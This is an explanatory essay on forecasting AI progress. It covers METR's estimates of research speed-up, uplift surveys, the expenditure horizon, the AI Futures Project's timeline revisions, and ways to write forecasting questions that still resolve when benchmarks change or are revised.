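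Naam points to a different explanation, which is faster growth in spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that this growth appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't establish how much came from AI. METR is confident that Anthropic did not scale up its training computation any faster than before, but Anthropic could still have hired more researchers, bought more data or run more experiments.

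The two explanations also overlap, because a company that pays for more AI agents is both spending more and automating more. Forecasters still need to separate them, because acceleration that comes from budgets will probably fade when budgets stop growing so fast, whereas if it comes from better AI, each new model can speed up work on the next one. METR found no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the result.

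Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up with the leaders. Catching up is often easier than leading, since others have already shown what works. A forecaster interested in the best models, whichever company makes them, therefore has good reason to give considerable weight to the lower figure of 1.4.

### How much faster people work

An experiment is the most direct way to measure uplift, the gain in people's speed or output when they use AI. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, the developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

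The measured slowdown is out of date, because most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured still matters, because most newer uplift figures are self-reported. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October 2026, users of the company's strongest internal model reported an average factor of about 12 in informal polls, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers those polls very weak evidence. People gave their answers little thought, and even a true gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

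Formal surveys have problems too. In a May 2026 review of an earlier risk report from Anthropic, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a survey about Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. Two changed answers would move that share from 22% to 33% or 11%.

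Records of finished work avoid wishful answers. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that, if each line of code is as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him.

A simple economic model shows why the assumptions matter. In the model, research output equals code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is the importance of code, and the amount of other work doesn't change.

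| Importance of code (s) | Output if code rises 8 times | Output if half of the new code is padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.33 | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 2 times |

So the same eightfold increase can represent anything from a modest gain to almost a tripling. Models that write longer programs than people do would inflate the count. A larger staff would too, unless the figures are per person.

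Uplift data are available earlier than the next model's scores, but careful trials take long enough that the tools can change before the results come out, as happened with the 2025 trial. Polls are quick and cheap, but they are the least reliable kind of evidence. They may still show a trend if people exaggerate by the same factor each time, although nobody has checked whether they do.

### The expenditure horizon

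In July 2026, METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is based on money instead of time. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a given problem. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR's first example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The measurement has three steps:

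1. Estimate what progress costs when people make it. Two leading contestants described six improvements that took about 140 hours and saved 9.8% of the training time. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind other contributions. Together, the estimates suggest around 16 hours for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.
2. Let AI agents improve a recent record, and count the cost of both the model and its experiments. METR ran six models for up to $10,000 each over about five days.
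3. Run the agents' solutions again to remove lucky results, and find the budget at which the agents' gains equal those that people would have made.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. Claude Opus 4.8 saved about 1.5% of the training time, which gave it the longest horizon, $3,300. GPT-5.5 saved about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. At the estimated rate, people would have saved about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because the other changes were too brittle.

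The result depends strongly on the estimated cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost from $2,500 to $10,000 makes both horizons about four times as long, while a lower assumed cost brings them close to zero. At the lowest assumed cost, the order of the two models also changes. The horizon is therefore better for comparing models on one problem than for measuring an agent's value.

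The pattern in the agents' results is more robust. They found some improvements cheaply and then progressed more and more slowly. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that this is typical, because agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. Redwood Research similarly estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of the human cost. If both are right, price alone won't slow automation much, and forecasters should pay more attention to which tasks agents still can't do.

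The expenditure horizon covers only agents that work alone, so it would miss a large gain from people and agents working together. It also requires a problem on which progress comes in small, measurable steps, and much research does not progress that way. If agents have already worked on the problem, the horizon is shorter because they have found the easy improvements. Training on the same problem also distorts the horizon, and METR found signs of contamination when it started agents from an older record.

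If agents stop falling behind people at large budgets, the two cost curves will no longer cross and there will be no horizon to measure. METR regards this as a possible sign of automated research if it happens across most research problems. The measure would then need to be replaced, as benchmarks do, but losing it this way would be more informative than another benchmark score of 98%.

### A forecast that changed its instruments

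In less than a year, the AI Futures Project has moved from benchmark trends towards evidence from real work. Its December 2025 model forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model relied mainly on METR's time horizons. It estimated how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) it would take to reach that horizon.

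In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published about three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, AI Futures Project added two other kinds of evidence, uplift and AI companies' revenue. The dates became only slightly earlier, but the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them.

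A clear advantage of uplift over a time horizon is that no task suite limits how far it can rise. However, a reader of AI Futures Project objected that even a very large gain for human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift indicates how much remains for people.

If people still have to do a share of the work at their old speed, total uplift can't exceed 1 divided by that share. An uplift of 2 means that people do at most half of the original work, and an uplift of 20 means at most 5%. But a company can't dismiss its engineers while that last 5% is essential. Rising uplift shows that the human share is shrinking, but predicting when it will reach zero still requires a guess about the hardest tasks.

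Revenue has no upper limit, and it shows that customers consider AI worth paying for. But it can rise because of price changes or better marketing as well as better models, and customers may take months to adopt a new ability. It is therefore a better measure of AI's economic effect than of the newest model's ability.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project again changed the main evidence for its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report on Anthropic, relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed progress substantially. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

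| Revision | Main evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | METR's time horizons | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| First quarter of 2026 | The same model, with new data | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | The speed-up of one laboratory's research | AI that can replace the best AI researchers, probably in 2027 |

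The last row is for a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, so the shift between August and November was larger than the dates in the table suggest. The November forecast also included a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

New data moved Kokotajlo's forecast date by about a year and a half with no change in method, but the new kinds of evidence in August hardly moved it. In November the data and the main evidence changed together, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. Publishing what the old method would have predicted from the new data would separate the two effects.

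The new evidence isn't independent of benchmarks either. METR's assessment is the most detailed public estimate of a laboratory's speed-up, and its central figure is the slope of an index made from test scores. Its other support comes from interviews, polls and data that Anthropic removed from the public version. A forecaster who treats METR's result as independent of the benchmark trend would count some of the same evidence twice.

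## Writing forecasts that survive a change of benchmark

The AI Futures Project could change its main evidence in November because the forecast was its own. People who write questions for tournaments and surveys have to decide in advance which measurement will settle a question, and by the resolution date the test may have saturated, changed or disappeared.

### How a question loses its test

The AI Digest survey for 2025 ran into several of these problems. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models' powers of persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question could not be scored. The OSWorld question did resolve, but an update in July had changed most of the tasks since people made their forecasts. On FrontierMath, the starting score of about 25% came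 from OpenAI and the final score from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own tests of the same starting model gave a score of no more than 18.7%. The year's progress was therefore 16 points using OpenAI's starting score, or 22 using Epoch AI's.

Metaculus has cancelled some AI questions. In March 2024, romeodean (2024) posted *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?*, which called for a simple count, and Metaculus annulled it when the year ended. Metaculus also annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, for which 185 forecasters had given a combined estimate of August 2032. An older question by Anthony, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, was about a contest in working out what pronouns refer to, and it ended as "ambiguous" after 72 people had made forecasts.

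Cancelling a question avoids resolving it arbitrarily, but it can bias forecasters' track records. Benchmarks become obsolete sooner when models improve quickly, so the cancelled questions may often be the ones on which low forecasts would have scored worst.

When a benchmark changes, a question's author can sometimes still resolve it. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one user asked whether AI would take less than a year to go from 50% success on 15- to 60-minute tasks to 50% success on one- to four-hour tasks. METR then switched to reporting time horizons. The user took the geometric mean of each range, 30 minutes and 2 hours, and found that models had reached the two levels about ten months apart. The first model's horizon was actually 29 minutes, but counting from a later date would only shorten the gap, so the answer was still yes. If the gap had been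 close to a year, the method of converting the ranges could have decided the answer.

### Naming a successor

It is more orderly to say in advance what will replace the test. In its survey for 2026, AI Digest asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizon. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies the question, an updated suite counts if it is a "clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length".

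It is debatable whether METR's own version 1.1 would have met that standard, since it cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues published in November is even harder to classify, because it adds open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision. A named judge can settle cases that the rules don't cover, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as AI progress. The judge may also have their own forecasts to defend. The AI Futures Project reports that Lifland stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard for this reason.

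Naming one particular replacement leaves less to judgment, but the replacement may fail too, as SWE-bench Pro did in less than five months.

### Forecasting an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can take in new tests without starting a new scale, so a question about it can outlast any one benchmark. The 2026 survey asks for the highest ECI score at the end of the year. Under the rule in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the latest official scores count even if Epoch AI has changed its method or benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

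The index contained 37 benchmarks when AI Digest wrote the question and 41 by June. Adding benchmarks also shifts old scores, and even a small shift could matter. Manifold's version of the question has answers in bands of five points, and Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, exactly where two bands meet. If the record-holder's score moved by 0.9 points, as Gemini 3 Pro's did, a correct answer could become wrong. Asking for a full probability distribution and scoring it on the exact number would make such shifts matter much less.

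### Making the question conditional

An author can also make a question conditional on a comparable measurement existing. In late 2025, a METR staff member who posts as Nikola asked colleagues how long the 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported something like its current measure. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance of more than 16 hours, and 10 gave a 29% chance of more than 32 hours. They gave the condition around a 60% chance of holding, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

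Multiplying these averages gives roughly a 41% chance that METR reports a comparable horizon above 16 hours, a 19% chance that it reports a shorter one and a 40% chance that it reports nothing comparable. Publishing only the 68% would hide the 40% chance of getting no comparable result.

Making a forecast conditional on a comparable measurement also distorts it if such a measurement is less likely when progress is fast. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and expects a comparable measurement in 80% of the slow cases but only 40% of the fast ones. If a measurement appears, the chance that progress was fast is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one in three. The conditional forecast for fast progress should therefore be 33%, although the forecaster believes its overall chance is 50%. Cotra's January forecast avoided this by including the unmeasurable case. Its 80th percentile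 was a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, but probably about 40 hours in reality.

METR's November update shows how much can depend on the wording of the condition. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take people about a work week. If that refers to 50% success and the new suite counts as comparable, both events in the staff poll happened, and the two averages earn log scores of −0.39 and −1.24, but if the new suite doesn't count, the poll has no result.

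Conditional questions can also help authors choose a test. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple before 2029. The median was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects by 2027, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. They would have learned little from scores above human level on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, because many already expected that benchmark to be saturated by 2027. The sample was tiny, but the approach is sensible because a forecasting question is more useful if its possible answers would change people's minds.

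### Letting a panel decide

In its pilot study, METR also had to define equal performance for models too far apart to compare on any single benchmark. It imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value using benchmarks and other evidence.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, the institute asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. On METR's usual curves, such a model would have a 50% horizon of roughly 32 to 80 hours, but version 1.1 of METR's test is unreliable above 16 hours, so participants were in effect forecasting the result of a test that METR had not yet built.

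The other question, which needs no test, is whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. LEAP defines this as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance and expected it in 2050 if it happens.

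A panel can weigh evidence that didn't exist when the question was written, but its members may interpret the definition differently or be replaced by people with other views. Panel questions are also easy to misread. In 2025 LEAP asked what share of its panelists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert said 23%. LEAP first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording. A forecaster could answer 25% because they expect a quarter of the panel to choose the scenario whatever happens, or because they see a one-in-four chance that everyone will. Asking forecasters separately for their own probability of the scenario and for their prediction of the panel's verdict would remove the confusion.

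For questions that may take decades to settle, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, which scores top forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgments, without waiting for the outcome. However, a forecaster who has noticed something the others missed may lose points by taking it into account.

### Asking about events in the world

Questions about revenue, publications or products avoid benchmarks, but they have their own definition problems. A reader of Astral Codex Ten regretted that a forecasting contest had annulled a 2025 question about an AI Starbucks order. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI proved a run of theorems, she decided that her prediction had failed, but Planned Obsolescence reports that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

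Even revenue needs a careful definition. The 2025 survey asked for annualized revenue, which extends the current rate over a full year. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used that measure, two used the year's total, and 22 didn't make clear which they used.

No published study has given forecasters the same question in each of these forms and compared the scores. The closest evidence is from comparisons of benchmark questions with other kinds. In the 2025 survey, 80% intervals contained the outcome an average of 81% of the time for the five benchmarks, 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. Three questions about OpenAI's risk levels could also be scored. All three levels rose, and the median forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30% had an average log score of −0.72, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

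These results suggest that real-world questions are harder to forecast, but they cover only a few such questions. Scores can also differ widely between contests. Prieto found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus series averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, compared with 0.7 in the later tournament, and showed no overall bias. A low score on a revenue question is no reason to drop it if the forecaster wants to know about revenue. Pairing it with a benchmark question would show whether an error came from misjudging the models or their effects.

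### Level, growth and change of test

A forecast of a time horizon can go wrong because today's level is wrong, because growth is faster or slower than expected, or because the test changes. Writing the three parts separately keeps them from disappearing into one number:

future horizon = today's horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time) × conversion factor

The conversion factor is a model's horizon on the new suite divided by its horizon on the old one. It is 1 if the suite stays the same.

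METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows this estimate projected 12 months ahead on an unchanged task suite, once with METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and once with the 3.6 months it reported in November.

| Level in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
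|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 16 hours | 50 hours |
| 12 hours | 39 hours | 121 hours |
| 66 hours | 217 hours | 665 hours |

The span from 16 to 665 hours combines extreme cases and is not a probability interval. The low end pairs the lowest level, 5 hours, with the slowest growth, and the high end pairs the highest level, 66 hours, with the fastest. Those two levels are the ends of a 95% interval, but the two doubling times are estimates with no probability attached. The span also doesn't account for any change of suite, although nearly all of it lies above 16 hours, the most that version 1.1 can measure reliably.

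For about the first 28 months, the level is a larger source of uncertainty than the growth rate. The interval for the level is 3.7 doublings wide, while the two growth rates lead to forecasts only 1.6 doublings apart after a year.

A probability interval takes some further assumptions:

1. Treat the level as roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. A 95% interval of 3.7 doublings then means a standard deviation of 0.95.
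2. Give growth an 80% chance of falling between the two rates. Its average is then 2.5 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.63.
3. Allow a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings for a new suite. Version 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 0.6 doublings and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.15.
4. If the three errors are independent, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 1.25 doublings.

The median forecast is then 69 hours, with an 80% interval from about 23 to 208 hours. If the level were known exactly, the interval would shrink to between 34 and 141 hours. The second and third assumptions are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably change. The errors probably aren't independent, because overestimating the latest horizon also makes recent growth look too fast. The interval should therefore be somewhat wider.

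For nine months after the February measurement, the same formula gives 29 hours at the slower rate and 68 at the faster one. Faisal reports a work week, about 40 hours, which is between the two. But that figure comes from the new suite, so a forecaster would need a result for Opus 4.6 on the new tasks to separate growth from the effect of changing the test.

### When old values change

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, as akimakimov (2026) recorded in *AGI Progress Journal* on 20 February. Eleven days later METR corrected its fitting mistake, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the new estimate as 11 hours and 59 minutes. A question asking whether any model released by the end of February would have a horizon above 14 hours would have resolved yes on the first estimate and no on the corrected one.

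Revisions to old models' horizons can also change a growth rate. A trader on Manifold noticed that version 1.1 had raised the horizons for late 2025, which makes growth in 2026 look slower. Suppose the record reaches 40 hours exactly a year after Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time is 3.9 months if that model's horizon is the original 289 minutes, and 4.1 months, which falls in a different answer band, if it is the 320 minutes from version 1.1. The survey actually fits a line to all the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months, so a revision to any one model's horizon matters less.

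The best default is probably to use the value that is current on the resolution date, from the version of the test named in the question. Corrections made by then count, because forecasters are trying to predict what models can do, not METR's errors, but a redesigned test doesn't automatically replace the old one. METR makes this rule workable by keeping the results of versions 1.0 and 1.1 on its page, with a dated list of updates. If the old version is no longer in use, whoever resolves the question can estimate a conversion factor from models tested on both versions. The question should also set a deadline for corrections, since a late correction doubled the error of the median OSWorld forecast for 2025.

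Forecasters can learn more from a miss if they record the values they started from. Suppose someone used the first estimate of 14.5 hours, assumed a doubling every seven months and predicted 48 hours for February 2027. METR then reports 60 hours on a new suite. Tests of the same models on both suites show that horizons are 25% shorter on the new one, so the result on the old suite would have been 80 hours.

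| Part | Forecast | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level in February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 12 hours | −0.27 |
| Growth over the year | 3.3 times | 6.7 times | +1.02 |
| Change of suite | None | 25% shorter | −0.42 |
| Total | 48 hours | 60 hours | +0.33 |

The forecast of 48 hours looks respectable, at only 20% below the outcome. But the forecaster underestimated growth by one doubling, and the other two errors happened to offset most of that error. Someone who looked only at the total would keep using a growth rate that was far too low.

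The same separation helps when a forecaster updates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's change raised the growth he expected over a year from 4.5-fold to eightfold. AI Futures Project gives three reasons for the updates: the faster trend on version 1.1, the results of new models and a closer analysis of existing data. Only the new models' results were new evidence about AI progress. To see how much they contributed, a forecaster can first recalculate the trend for the old models on the new suite, then add the new models.
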